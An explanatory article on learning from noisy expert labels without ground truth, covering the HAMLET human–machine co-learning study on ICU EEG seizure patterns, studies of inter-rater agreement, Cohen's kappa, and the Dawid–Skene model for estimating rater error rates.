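# Training a classifier on noisy expert labels with no ground truth: co-learning between raters and models

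## Expert labels when there is no answer key

Supervised machine learning trains a program on examples that people have already labelled. Often those labels can be checked against a known outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. Other labels can't be checked, and the best evidence for them is the opinion of trained experts, who disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves. Co-learning is a method for these cases. A program learns from the experts' labels, the experts review the labels that its predictions contradict most strongly, and the program then learns from the corrected set.

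Brain monitoring in intensive care is a good example. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and it can show seizures in patients who lie still. For *HAMLET*, Deiss, Biswal and colleagues (2018) cut recordings from a Massachusetts hospital into 16-second stretches. A clinical expert, who could also see six seconds of signal on either side, gave each stretch one of six labels: seizure, "other", or one of four patterns that are easy to confuse with seizures. The four patterns are periodic discharges (sharp waves that recur at regular intervals) and rhythmic delta activity (a run of slow, regular waves), each either lateralized (on one side of the brain) or generalized (on both). Suppose the expert labels a stretch "seizure" and a colleague calls it lateralized periodic discharges. No later test can show who was right, and neither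 can whether the patient recovers.

A classifier is a program that assigns items to categories. In this case, it assigns each stretch of EEG one of the six labels. During training it adjusts its parameters so that its outputs match the labels in a training set as closely as possible. Its developers then score it on a test set of labelled items held back from training. For each item, the classifier outputs a predicted probability for every category, such as 0.80 for seizure, 0.15 for lateralized periodic discharges and 0.05 spread over the rest. The category with the highest probability is its prediction.

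Without an answer key, these numbers reflect the expert's judgments rather than confirmed seizures. The training set contains only stretches that an expert called seizures, so the 0.80 is an estimate of what that expert would say. The test labels come from the same source, so a classifier that scores 90% on them matches the expert nine times in ten, but we don't know how often it is right.

### Oracles, hidden labels and kinds of error

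A rater is a person who assigns labels to items, and an expert rater has professional training in the task. An oracle is a source that always gives the correct label. In EEG, the closest thing to an oracle is the epilepsy monitoring unit, where staff record a patient continuously until an attack happens and they can see whether it was epileptic. Yuan, Katyal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility of the IFCN criteria for identifying interictal epileptiform discharges by experts*, used 100 short recordings from patients who had been monitored this way. Monitoring shows whether a patient's attacks are epileptic, but whether a particular spike on the trace was epileptic still has to be inferred from that. The 16-second recordings from intensive care have no comparable reference.

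The hidden label is the correct label that an item presumably has, although nobody can observe it. If the stretch above really was a seizure, its hidden label is "seizure", whatever the two readers wrote down. Establishing the truth about a recording would require all the available information, including the clinical history and EEG from before and after (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*).

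Labels miss the hidden label in more than one way. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and psychometrics, where people have worried about faulty measurement for much longer. They write the label that rater $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the hidden label, $\beta_j$ is error from the item itself, $\rho_i$ is the rater's stable tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is error caused by something on that occasion, such as fatigue or distraction.

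Random error, represented by $\sigma_{ijt}$, falls in different directions on similar items, so it averages out. For example, a tired reader may mistake a generalized discharge for a lateralized one, then make the opposite mistake an hour later. Systematic error repeats in the same direction on similar items, so more labels from the same source don't remove it. Yuan and colleagues describe EEG readers as "over-callers" and "under-callers". An over-caller has a consistently low threshold for calling a sharp wave epileptic, and $\rho_i$ represents this bias. Errors that all raters share on the same kind of item go into $\beta_j$. These are the hardest to deal with because comparing raters doesn't reveal them.

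Chew and colleagues also include ambiguity in $\beta_j$, but for co-learning it helps to separate it from difficulty. An item is ambiguous when competent raters may differ because the item or the category definition does not settle the label. For example, under the standard American terminology for critical-care EEG (Hirsch, 2021), discharges that average more than 2.5 per second over ten seconds count as a seizure. Above 1.0 and up to 2.5 per second, they fall on the "ictal-interictal continuum", which is synonymous with "possible seizure" and which Hirsch describes as a concept still under development, with "no broad consensus". So 26 discharges in ten seconds count as a seizure and 25 as a possible seizure, but a rater choosing among six labels has no label for "possible seizure". Experts tend to miss the right answer on a difficult item, whereas an ambiguous item may not have a single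 right answer, in which case sending it back for correction makes little sense. Chew and colleagues allow for this with a second version of their model, meant for subjective tasks such as judging hate speech, in which each rater has their own true label.

### Consistency, accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Consistency, or reliability, is how much labels agree, either across raters or across one rater's repeated judgments. Accuracy is how well labels match the hidden label. A reader who marked every stretch of a recording "other" would be perfectly consistent but would miss every seizure.

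Consistency limits accuracy. When two raters give an item different labels, at most one of them is right, so if they agree on a share $p_o$ of the items, their average accuracy cannot exceed $p_o + (1 - p_o)/2$. Agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, since two raters who agree on everything may be wrong about everything. The same arithmetic applies to one rater who labels the items twice. Random error lowers both kinds of agreement. A fixed habit of over-calling does not affect a rater's agreement with himself, but differences in habit lower agreement between raters. Neither comparison can reveal a mistake that everyone makes.

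Raw agreement also misleads when one category is much more common than the others, because raters will then agree often by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if each rater handed out labels at random, at his own usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

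Say two raters read the same 100 stretches, agree on 80 of them, and each say "no seizure" 90 times. By chance alone, both would say "no seizure" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would say "seizure" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so $p_e$ = 0.82. Then κ = (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11, slightly worse than chance. κ is this low because the raters never agreed on a seizure. Each rater labeled ten stretches as seizures, all ten of which the other called clear, and these account for the 20 disagreements.

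Real data can show a milder form of the same thing. In 2021 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on only 23% of the papers, but that about half of the accepted list would change if the conference ran its review again. Together, these figures imply that each committee accepted about 23% of the papers and that kappa was about 0.35.

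Kappa depends on how common each category is, so values from different datasets are hard to compare. The terms for its ranges, such as "moderate" and "substantial", are conventions. Kappa also measures only consistency.

### How much experts differ

The largest test of EEG readers on these patterns is *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023). Thirty experts from 18 institutions, all with subspecialty training, independently labeled ten-second segments using the same six categories as in the opening example. The 50,697 segments came from 2,711 recordings at Massachusetts General Hospital. One expert scored about 1,000 segments, while another scored more than 45,000.

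Two experts agreed on 52% of segments on average (kappa 0.42), and an expert agreed with the group's consensus on 65% (kappa 0.61). If each segment had one correct label, then by the ceiling above, 52% agreement means the experts' average accuracy was at most about 76%.

Jing and colleagues then looked at where the disagreement came from. A reader who lowers his threshold for "seizure" catches more seizures but raises more false alarms, and plotting these two rates at different thresholds gives a curve. More skilled readers would sit on a higher curve. A single curve accounted for most of the variation between the experts (a median of 95%), so they seem to have similar skill and different thresholds. A single curve fit less well (75%) when the analysis compared the share of real cases that a reader caught with the share of his calls that were correct. Without ground truth, "real" and "correct"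 can only mean agreement with other experts, so this analysis would not detect an error that all 30 shared. The difference in thresholds matters when training a classifier on one expert's labels, because that expert's threshold affects every label.

Written criteria do not always improve agreement between experts. Yuan and colleagues asked nine experts to judge 200 brief waveforms as epileptic or not, then to judge them again at least 30 days later while ticking off six official criteria. Agreement was almost unchanged, at 0.48 before and 0.47 after on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. The experts became more reluctant to call a waveform epileptic, so the criteria shifted their thresholds without bringing them closer together. All nine already knew the criteria, which may partly explain why agreement did not improve.

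Experts agree with themselves more than they agree with each other. In *Intra-rater Reliability in EEG Interpretation by Experts* (Yuan, Katyal and colleagues, 2025), thirteen experts read 100 full-length EEGs twice, at least 60 days apart, without knowing that the recordings were the same. They gave the same answer 96% of the time on generalized epileptic abnormalities, 90% on focal ones and 82% on whether there was any non-epileptic abnormality. Experts who were more confident in their ability to spot focal epileptic abnormalities were less consistent in identifying them, so it is risky to treat an expert's confidence as a measure of reliability.

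Marking individual seizures is harder. In *Expert Agreement on Identification and Characterization of Electrographic Seizures* (Castellano, Jain and colleagues, 2023), 19 epilepsy specialists read clips containing 411 events that earlier readers had marked as seizures. Half of these events got a mark from only 6 of the 19, and a quarter got one from 16 or more. Three of the specialists had seen the material before, and their kappas with their own earlier readings were 0.45, 0.55 and 0.67. Some of the change may come from the format, because they had first read whole recordings and later read clips.

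*Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists* (Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues, 2021) found higher agreement, 97% on seizures and status epilepticus (prolonged seizure activity) across 1,528 twenty-minute recordings. But agreement about a rare event can be mostly agreement that it is absent. Alsherbini and colleagues, some of whom work for the maker of the EEG device they studied, had five to seven experts read each of 604 recordings. At least 80% of the readers agreed that status epilepticus was present in two recordings and absent in 580. When the researchers instead took the majority vote of three readers, a common practice, the number of positive recordings ranged from 4 to 18 depending on which three they picked.

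The same problem arises outside medicine. Geologists reconstruct past ocean temperatures from the shells of planktonic foraminifera, single-celled organisms that specialists sort into species by eye. In *Reproducibility of species recognition in modern planktonic foraminifera*, Al-Sabouni, Fenton and colleagues (2018) asked 21 researchers to name the same two sets of 300 shells, some working from the shells and some from photographs. An empty shell contains no DNA, so there was no way to look up the correct species. Depending on the test, all participants agreed on between an eighth and a quarter of the shells. The team scored each participant against the most common name for each shell, and they point out that this consensus may not be the true species. In a few cases two names tied, and the team chose between them alphabetically.

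Two participants repeated the shell test a year later. One gave the same names to 96% of the larger shells, the other to 68%. The second participant matched the consensus about 74% of the time in both tests, but on partly different species, so the unchanged score hid a change in how they applied the names. People who had learned from the same teacher tended to agree more, as one would expect if teachers pass on their systematic errors along with their skill. How much these disagreements matter depends on how the labels are used. Temperature estimates from the disputed counts mostly stayed within the method's normal error of about 1°C, because people tended to confuse species that live in similar water, but estimates of species diversity varied far more.

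### Why active learning does not fit

Active learning is the usual answer to scarce expert time. The classifier starts from a small labelled set, a selection rule picks the unlabelled items with the least certain predictions, and an oracle labels them. This saves a lot of work when the oracle's answers are correct. Here the oracle is a fallible expert, and the rule tends to pick the items he is least reliable on. Deiss and colleagues note that experts often disagree about cases on the boundary between categories, and a classifier's probabilities are likely to be split on the same cases. Active learning also gives no reason to revisit a label once the expert has supplied it. The standard remedy in medicine is to have several experts label everything, but this is too expensive at the scale needed to train a classifier, and the result still depends on who is on the panel.

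Active learning typically selects examples the classifier is unsure about, such as a stretch of EEG with probabilities of 0.48 for seizure and 0.46 for periodic discharges. Co-learning instead selects examples where the classifier confidently disagrees with the expert, such as a stretch that the expert labelled "seizure" but to which the classifier gives a probability of 0.97 for periodic discharges.

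Experts first label a set of items, and a classifier trains on those labels. A selection rule then flags the items where the classifier gives a high probability to a category other than the expert's. An expert reviews each flagged item and either keeps or changes its label. The classifier trains further on the revised labels, and the cycle can repeat.

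## The co-learning loop in the HAMLET seizure study

The term co-learning, as used here, comes from HAMLET, the "Human And Machine co-LEarning Technique" that Deiss and colleagues built for intensive-care EEG. They adapted it from co-training, in which two models supply each other with labels, by replacing one model with a human expert. They expected the classifier to improve as its labels improved, and the expert to become more consistent by seeing where his own labels conflicted.

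### The recordings and their first labels

The recordings came from 155 patients in the neurological intensive care unit at Massachusetts General Hospital and totaled 4,176 hours, an average of 27 hours per patient. Nineteen electrodes each produced 200 readings a second. The team filtered out high-frequency noise and subtracted the signals of paired electrodes to get 16 channels, so the classifier received each 16-second stretch as 16 rows of 3,200 numbers.

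The team already knew that experts would disagree about such data. *Efficient Labeling Technique and Interpretable Deep Neural Network* (Deiss, 2018), a master's thesis on the same project, describes a trial in which three experts each labelled 5,103 ten-second stretches from 100 patients, choosing among eight labels. The three pairs of experts agreed on 31%, 45% and 49% of the stretches, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.37. On 791 stretches, all three experts gave different labels. Two of the experts each found more than 1,300 seizures and the third found 65, so a classifier trained on the third expert's labels would have had very few seizures to learn from.

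Labelling stretches one at a time was also slow and expensive. According to the thesis, the hospital instead used a program that sorted each patient's stretches into clusters of similar ones. An expert looked at random members of a cluster until he was confident what it contained, then gave every stretch in it the same label. Jing, d'Angremont and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid annotation of seizures and interictal-ictal-injury continuum EEG patterns*, tested a refined version on 97 patients. The program produced about 27 clusters per patient, and experts labelled only the most central stretch of each. This took them a median of four minutes per patient, whereas one of the researchers estimated that labelling 24 hours of EEG by hand takes two to four hours. A classifier trained on the resulting labels agreed with individual experts 62.6% of the time. The experts agreed with each other about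 as often, at 63.8%, after the researchers had settled some two-to-one splits in favour of the majority.

It is unclear which method produced HAMLET's first labels. Deiss and colleagues write that a clinical expert labelled every stretch manually, and one chapter of the thesis repeats this. Other chapters present the cluster labels as the easily obtained, low-quality starting point that co-learning would then refine. The recordings contain about 940,000 stretches. At five seconds each, labelling them would take one person some 1,300 hours, so clusters seem more likely. If so, many of the labels that HAMLET later contradicted were ones that no expert had given to the individual stretch. Correcting them would still be useful, but it would be weak evidence that experts learn from the machine.

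The team set aside the stretches labelled "other", which left 390,486. Of these, 33% were seizures, 30% lateralized periodic discharges, 22% generalized periodic discharges, 8% generalized rhythmic delta activity and 7% lateralized rhythmic delta activity. From this pool they drew 20,000 stretches, with the five categories equally common, and used 16,000 for training and 4,000 for testing. No patient's data appeared in both sets. A classifier that guessed at random would be right 20% of the time. Without "other" as a category, the loop cannot correct an expert who has mistaken harmless activity for a seizure, because the classifier can only propose a different abnormal pattern.

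### The classifier and its memory

HAMLET begins with an embedding function $f$, which turns stretch $i$ into a shorter list of numbers $e_i = f(i)$, called its embedding. Ideally, stretches with similar patterns get similar embeddings. The main version, HAMLET-CNN, learns $f$ from the expert's labels using a convolutional neural network, which slides small filters along the signal and so can detect a shape wherever it occurs. A second version, HAMLET-CAE, learns $f$ without labels using a convolutional auto-encoder, which learns to compress each stretch and then rebuild it from the compressed version.

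A memory holds the embeddings of 512 reference stretches, $r_1$ to $r_{512}$. HAMLET compares each new stretch with all of them by cosine similarity:

$$s_k = \frac{e_i \cdot r_k}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert r_k \rVert}$$

The similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The embedding and the 512 similarities then go into a dense layer $g$, a small network with 1,024 hidden units that outputs a probability for each of the five categories. The examples in the memory can help to explain the prediction.

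### The four steps of an iteration

1. HAMLET trains the embedding function. In the first iteration it starts from scratch, and in later ones it only adjusts the existing function to the revised labels.
2. It fills the memory. Within each category, a clustering algorithm (k-means) groups similar embeddings, and HAMLET picks references from across the groups. Each category gets an equal share of the memory, about 102 places, so that common patterns don't crowd out rare ones.
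3. It trains the dense layer on the labelled stretches.
4. It flags stretches where its prediction confidently contradicts the label, and an expert looks at them again.

Deiss and colleagues propose three rules for choosing the flagged items. Each rule considers only stretches where the classifier's top category differs from the label, and ranks them by a different measure of certainty. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the classifier gives to category $j$ for stretch $i$. The highest-confidence rule ranks by the top probability:

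$$c_i = \max_j \, p_{ij}$$

Margin sampling ranks by the gap between the two most likely categories, $j_1$ and $j_2$:

$$m_i = p_{ij_1} - p_{ij_2}$$

The entropy rule ranks by how widely the probability is spread over all five categories:

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{5} p_{ij} \log p_{ij}$$

Entropy is 0 when one category has all the probability and largest when all five are equally likely.

HAMLET uses these three formulas to pick labelled items with confident predictions, which have a high $c_i$, a large $m_i$ or a low $H_i$. Active learning uses the same formulas to pick unlabelled items with uncertain predictions.

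The three rules can rank the same stretches differently. Suppose the expert labelled two stretches as seizures. For stretch A, the classifier gives 0.80 to lateralized periodic discharges and 0.20 to seizure. For stretch B, it gives 0.78 to lateralized periodic discharges and 0.055 to each of the other four categories. Highest confidence puts A first, as does entropy (0.50 against 0.83, using natural logarithms). Margin sampling puts B first, because its margin is 0.725 and A's is 0.60. But the loop only uses the top of each ranking, where one category has nearly all the probability and the three rules give almost the same order. When the team tested 128 suggestions from each rule, the expert accepted 92.19% for highest confidence, 91.41% for margin sampling and 93.75% for entropy. Deiss and colleagues suggest that entropy may be the best indicator, but the largest difference between rules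 is three stretches out of 128.

### What the expert sees

Along with a flagged stretch, the expert sees the label HAMLET suggests and a reference stretch that resembles it. If HAMLET predicts category $c$, it picks the most similar reference in that category:

$$r^* = \underset{r_k \in c}{\arg\max} \; s_k$$

The reference comes with its earlier label, preferably one given by the same expert. For example, an expert who called a stretch a seizure might see a similar stretch from another patient that he had labelled as lateralized periodic discharges. If he can't find a relevant difference between the two, one of his labels should change.

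Deiss and colleagues expected this to help experts learn faster by reminding them how they had labelled similar stretches. They also write that a suggestion with an explanation is "far less likely to be ignored by the expert". That helps when the suggestion is right, but when it is wrong, the same display can cause anchoring, in which seeing a suggestion pulls the expert's judgment towards it. HAMLET searches for $r^*$ only within the predicted category, so it can find a supporting example for any prediction. The comparison would be fairer if the expert also saw the most similar reference with his original label.

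Another limitation of the display is that it can reduce an expert's random errors while leaving his systematic errors in place, because it shows him his own earlier labels. An expert who over-calls seizures will put those errors in the seizure section of the memory. Seeing them again may help him apply his threshold more consistently, but it gives him no reason to think the threshold is too low.

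The team checked whether the classifier relied on references from the right category. For each category, they took the 16 references with the largest weights in the dense layer and counted how many belonged to that category. The count was 12 for lateralized rhythmic delta activity, 11 for generalized rhythmic delta activity and 10 for lateralized periodic discharges, but only 6 for seizures and 4 for generalized periodic discharges. Picking references at random would give about 3. So the references are a reasonable guide to how HAMLET reaches some of its predictions, but a poor guide for seizures.

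Others have developed the idea further. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) found that users classified these patterns more accurately with help from an interpretable model. In *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025) apply example-based explanation to the epileptic discharges that occur between seizures. Their model shows similar EEGs from the training set and how they match in discharge shape and location on the scalp.

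### Results of one iteration

Before any relabelling, HAMLET-CNN matched 39.36% of the test labels. In a separate experiment, where the test patients also appeared in the training set, it matched 75.91%. Deiss and colleagues see the gap as confirmation that the labels are inconsistent, because experts usually keep to one standard within a patient but find this hard across patients. Inconsistency may explain part of the gap, but EEG patterns also differ between patients, and a classifier trained on part of someone's recording has an easier task on the rest of it even if every label is right. Labelling by cluster would also widen the gap, since it automatically gives similar stretches from one patient the same label.

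The team then ran one iteration with the highest-confidence rule, and an expert re-evaluated 837 stretches, about 4% of the 20,000. On the re-evaluated stretches in the test set, HAMLET-CNN's accuracy rose from 7.03% to 68.75%, the result highlighted in the abstract. On the full test set, it rose from 39.36% to 40.75%.

The larger gain comes mostly from how the team chose the stretches. They flagged stretches where the classifier's prediction differed from the label, so accuracy on them started near zero. The expert then changed most of the labels to match the classifier's predictions. If he accepted about nine in ten suggestions here, as in the comparison of the three rules, the old classifier would have scored around 90% against the new labels without retraining. The retrained classifier scored 68.75%. The paper doesn't report the old classifier's score on the new labels or the new classifier's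 score on the old ones, so the effect of the new labels can't be separated from the effect of retraining.

The published percentages can be used to estimate how the classifiers did on the rest of the test set. The counts below are inferred from those percentages and do not appear in the paper. The percentages for re-evaluated test stretches all correspond to whole numbers out of 128. For example, 7.03% is 9 and 68.75% is 88. The full-test percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 3,968 (31 × 128), but not out of the nominal 4,000. HAMLET processed data in batches of 128, so the scoring program probably dropped an incomplete final batch.

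| Classifier | Correct on 128 re-evaluated stretches | Correct on all 3,968 | Change on the other 3,840 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMLET-CNN | 9 → 88 (+79) | 1,562 → 1,617 (+55) | −24 |
| HAMLET-CAE | 14 → 87 (+73) | 1,526 → 1,550 (+24) | −49 |
| Plain CNN | 8 → 88 (+80) | 1,543 → 1,650 (+107) | +27 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1 → 18 (+17) | 835 → 918 (+83) | +66 |

The plain CNN is the same convolutional network without the memory, and the multilayer perceptron is a simpler network that did little better than guessing. HAMLET-CNN gained 79 correct answers on the re-evaluated stretches but 55 overall, so it lost 24 elsewhere. The plain CNN gained 80 on the re-evaluated stretches and 107 overall, including 27 elsewhere. Both changes elsewhere are below 1% of the other 3,840 stretches. Training the same network twice from different random starting points could plausibly produce differences of this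 size, and the paper gives no results from repeated runs. These results give no clear sign that one round of relabelling helped the classifiers on stretches whose labels had stayed the same.

The last column may overstate the results on untouched labels, because the 3,840 stretches may include some that the expert re-evaluated. Deiss and colleagues recommend dividing the expert's effort between training and test data in proportion to their size, which would put a fifth of the 837, or 167, in the test data. If the scoring program again dropped an incomplete batch, 128 of these would remain. The other 39 would be among the 3,840, where they would probably have raised the "after" scores. Without them, either convolutional network would have about 24 fewer correct answers on untouched labels than the last column suggests.

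After retraining, HAMLET-CNN confused the two lateralized patterns with seizures less often, but it also recognised seizures less well. In effect, it became less likely to label something a seizure. This would be an improvement if the first labels had too many seizures and a loss if they had about the right number. The study doesn't show which was the case.

### Revised test labels

Deiss and colleagues acknowledge that revising the test labels does not improve the model, but they did it because it "improves the quality of the experiment as a whole". This argument has some merit, because a perfect classifier would score only 90% if a tenth of the test labels were wrong. A classifier that had learned to avoid the expert's mistakes could even score lower as a result, so the small drops in the table do not prove that HAMLET-CNN got worse at finding the hidden label.

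The expert only reviewed test labels that the classifier disputed. Where the classifier had made the same mistake as the expert, the wrong label stayed and the mistake still counted as correct, so this kind of revision favours the classifier. Also scoring the classifier against test labels fixed before the loop started would have shown how much of the gain depended on the revisions. To get better labels, the team could have asked several experts to relabel a random sample of test stretches without seeing the old labels or the predictions. This would have taken more expert time per corrected label, because many of the sampled labels would already have been right.

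In each experiment, the team trained the model for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and kept the version with the highest accuracy on the same test set used to report results, which makes small gains harder to interpret. Test accuracy fluctuates from one epoch to the next, so the highest value tends to be partly due to chance. The published accuracies are therefore likely to be somewhat too high, both before and after relabelling. The usual precaution is to choose the version on a separate validation set and use the test set once at the end.

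### What the study did not measure

The paper states that experts become more consistent during co-learning, but it reports no measurement of this. In a direct test, the same expert would label one set of stretches twice before the loop and a comparable set twice afterwards. The test would also need a control group of experts who spent the same time relabelling without suggestions, because practice alone might make people more consistent.

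The expert acceptance rate of 91–94% in the cases where HAMLET-CNN was most certain is hard to interpret for a similar reason. By the same reconstruction, the model's predictions differed from 2,406 of the 3,968 test labels. The first labels may have been very poor, which would make sense if they came from clusters, but anchoring could also produce a high acceptance rate. Blind relabelling, in which the expert judges a stretch again without seeing the first label or the model's prediction, would help distinguish these explanations, but the study did not include it.

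The team also didn't send back a control sample of stretches that the classifier had not flagged, which would have shown how many labels change regardless of the classifier. The retest by Castellano and colleagues showed that experts change many labels on a second reading without any prompting. Deiss and colleagues don't specify whether the expert who reviewed the flagged stretches had supplied the first labels. If it was someone else, some of the corrections may reflect only a difference in the two experts' thresholds.

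The team ran the loop only once, so HAMLET provides no evidence on whether repeated iterations keep improving the labels or lead to a shared mistake. *Smile*, a follow-up by Cao, Tao and colleagues that included several of the same researchers, describes a larger EEG labelling system that flags confident disagreements in the same way. They ran it for two rounds with three experts, starting from labels that had been spread through clusters and that they call "noisy". To save time, the program also grouped the flagged two-second segments into clusters. The experts reviewed only the segment closest to the centre of each cluster, and their majority vote became the new label for the whole cluster.

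Agreement among the three experts rose over the two rounds, measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The classifier's score also rose, slightly on the full test set and steeply on the relabelled part, but Cao and colleagues again revised the test labels as they went. The rise in expert agreement is closer to the evidence that HAMLET lacked, but it has other possible explanations. The classifier selected new segments for each round, and the later ones may have been easier. The experts may also have agreed more because the labelling screen showed them all the same predictions, on a map of the segments coloured by predicted label.

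## Estimating the hidden label and each rater's reliability

In HAMLET, each stretch of EEG had a single label, and the classifier was the only check on it. When several experts label the same items, their disagreements show roughly how often each one is wrong, even without the right answers. Using those error rates can give a better guess at the hidden label than a majority vote, which counts a careless rater's label as much as a good rater's.

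### Error rates from disagreement alone

Suppose raters choose between two labels, seizure and no seizure, that the two kinds of item are equally common, and that each rater is equally accurate on both. Rater $j$ is right with probability $a_j$. It is easier to work with $c_j = 2a_j - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who flips a coin. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if they make their errors independently,

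$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ agree}) = a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j) = \frac{1 + c_i c_j}{2}$$

Let $m_{ij}$ be twice this agreement rate minus 1. It equals $c_i c_j$, and anyone can calculate it from the labels.

With two raters, this doesn't settle much. Agreement on 58% of items gives $m_{12} = 0.16$, which fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6, but also 0.7 and 0.7. A third rater adds two more pairs, and then the equations have a solution:

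$$c_1^2 = \frac{m_{12}\, m_{13}}{m_{23}}$$

Suppose rater 1 agrees with each of the other two on 58% of items, while those two agree with each other on 52%. Then $c_1^2 = 0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64$, so $c_1$ is 0.8 and rater 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for each of the other two.

These accuracies can now decide individual items. Suppose rater 1 calls a stretch a seizure and the other two don't. Rater 1 is nine times as likely to say "seizure" when there is one as when there isn't (0.9 against 0.1). Each of the others says "no seizure" with probability 0.4 if there is a seizure and 0.6 if there isn't. Starting from even odds, the odds of a seizure are

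$$9 \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2 = 4$$

A seizure is therefore 80% likely, and the majority is probably wrong. Outvoting rater 1 would take six raters, each with an accuracy of 0.6.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Real raters, such as over-callers, make some mistakes more often than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, set out a model that allows for this and works with any number of categories. Their data came from five anaesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

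The model has two sets of unknowns. The first is the frequency $\pi_k$ of each category $k$. The second is a confusion matrix for each rater, whose entry $\theta^{(j)}_{kl}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives the label $l$ to an item whose hidden label is $k$. If $y_{ij}$ is rater $j$'s label for item $i$, the probability of all the labels together is

$$\prod_i \sum_k \pi_k \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{k\,y_{ij}}$$

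The aim is to find the frequencies and confusion matrices that make this as large as possible. The error rates and the hidden labels each have to be estimated from the other, so expectation-maximization (EM) alternates between them. It starts with a rough guess at the labels, usually setting the probability of each label to the share of raters who chose it.

The maximization step treats the current guesses as if they were the truth and counts how often each rater matched them. With $q_{ik}$ as the current probability that item $i$ belongs to category $k$, and $N$ items,

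$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_{ik} \qquad\qquad \theta^{(j)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l} q_{ik}}{\sum_i q_{ik}}$$

The expectation step then uses these rates to update the guess for each item, as in the example with three raters:

$$q_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{k\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m \pi_m \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{m\,y_{ij}}}$$

The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", although it can settle on a local optimum, so people commonly run it from several starting points.

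A confusion matrix lets the model correct one rater's systematic error, provided that other raters don't share it. Suppose a rater over-calls seizures, labeling 95% of seizures and 30% of periodic discharges as "seizure" and the rest as "periodic discharges". A "seizure" label from this rater is weak evidence, since it is only about three times as likely for a seizure as for a discharge. A "periodic discharges" label is much stronger evidence, because it is 14 times as likely for a discharge as for a seizure.

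*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) works through a real case with two categories. Three experienced readers looked at chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, and noted whether the lining of the lungs had thickened. All three saw no thickening in 1,513 of the men and thickening in 34, and they disagreed on the other 145.

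| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, estimated by the model | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Missed cases, estimated by the model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Missed cases, measured against the majority | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |

The readers look more accurate when measured against the majority vote than they do under the model, partly because each reader's own vote helps to decide the majority, and partly because a case that two readers missed is counted as negative. The model puts the share of men with thickening at 5.4%, whereas the majority vote gives 4.5%. The model's estimates imply that a man flagged only by reader 1 has about a 27% chance of having the condition, and a man flagged only by reader 2 about 6%. A majority vote would label both men negative. The estimates are rough because there are so few positive cases, and the standard errors on the missed-case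 rates are between 11 and 17 percentage points.

### Assumptions behind the estimates

The method needs at least three raters to estimate every unknown from the labels alone. With two categories and $R$ raters, the unknowns are $2R$ error rates and one class frequency. The raters can produce $2^R$ combinations of labels, whose frequencies supply $2^R - 1$ independent numbers. Two raters leave five unknowns and three numbers, so some of the unknowns have to come from elsewhere. Three raters give seven of each, and Walter and Irwig show that three is also the minimum with more categories. With the six EEG categories and three raters, there would be 95 unknowns. Many of them are rates of rare confusions, such as one expert mistaking generalized rhythmic delta activity for a seizure, and estimating those takes many items.

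Having enough numbers does not guarantee a unique answer. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) reports that in 1979 nobody knew under what conditions the model had a unique answer. Later proofs of uniqueness used the joint frequencies of labels from three raters at a time.

Those proofs still leave one ambiguity. In the first example, $c_1^2 = 0.64$ also has the solution $c_1 = -0.8$, which would make rater 1 right 10% of the time and the others 40%. If we also swap the meanings of "seizure" and "no seizure", every combination of labels keeps the same probability. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) points out that the categories are interchangeable in this way however many there are. With six categories, there are 720 equivalent versions. We can't tell from the labels which version is right, so we have to assume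 that raters do better than chance.

Starting EM from the majority vote is one way of making this assumption. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) builds it into its software through a prior, which has roughly the effect of adding eight imaginary ratings per category to each rater's record, 60% of them correct. The prior also helps because, without it, EM often estimates an error rate as exactly 0 because the rater never made that mistake in the data. A single label from that rater can then rule out a category, regardless of the other raters' labels.

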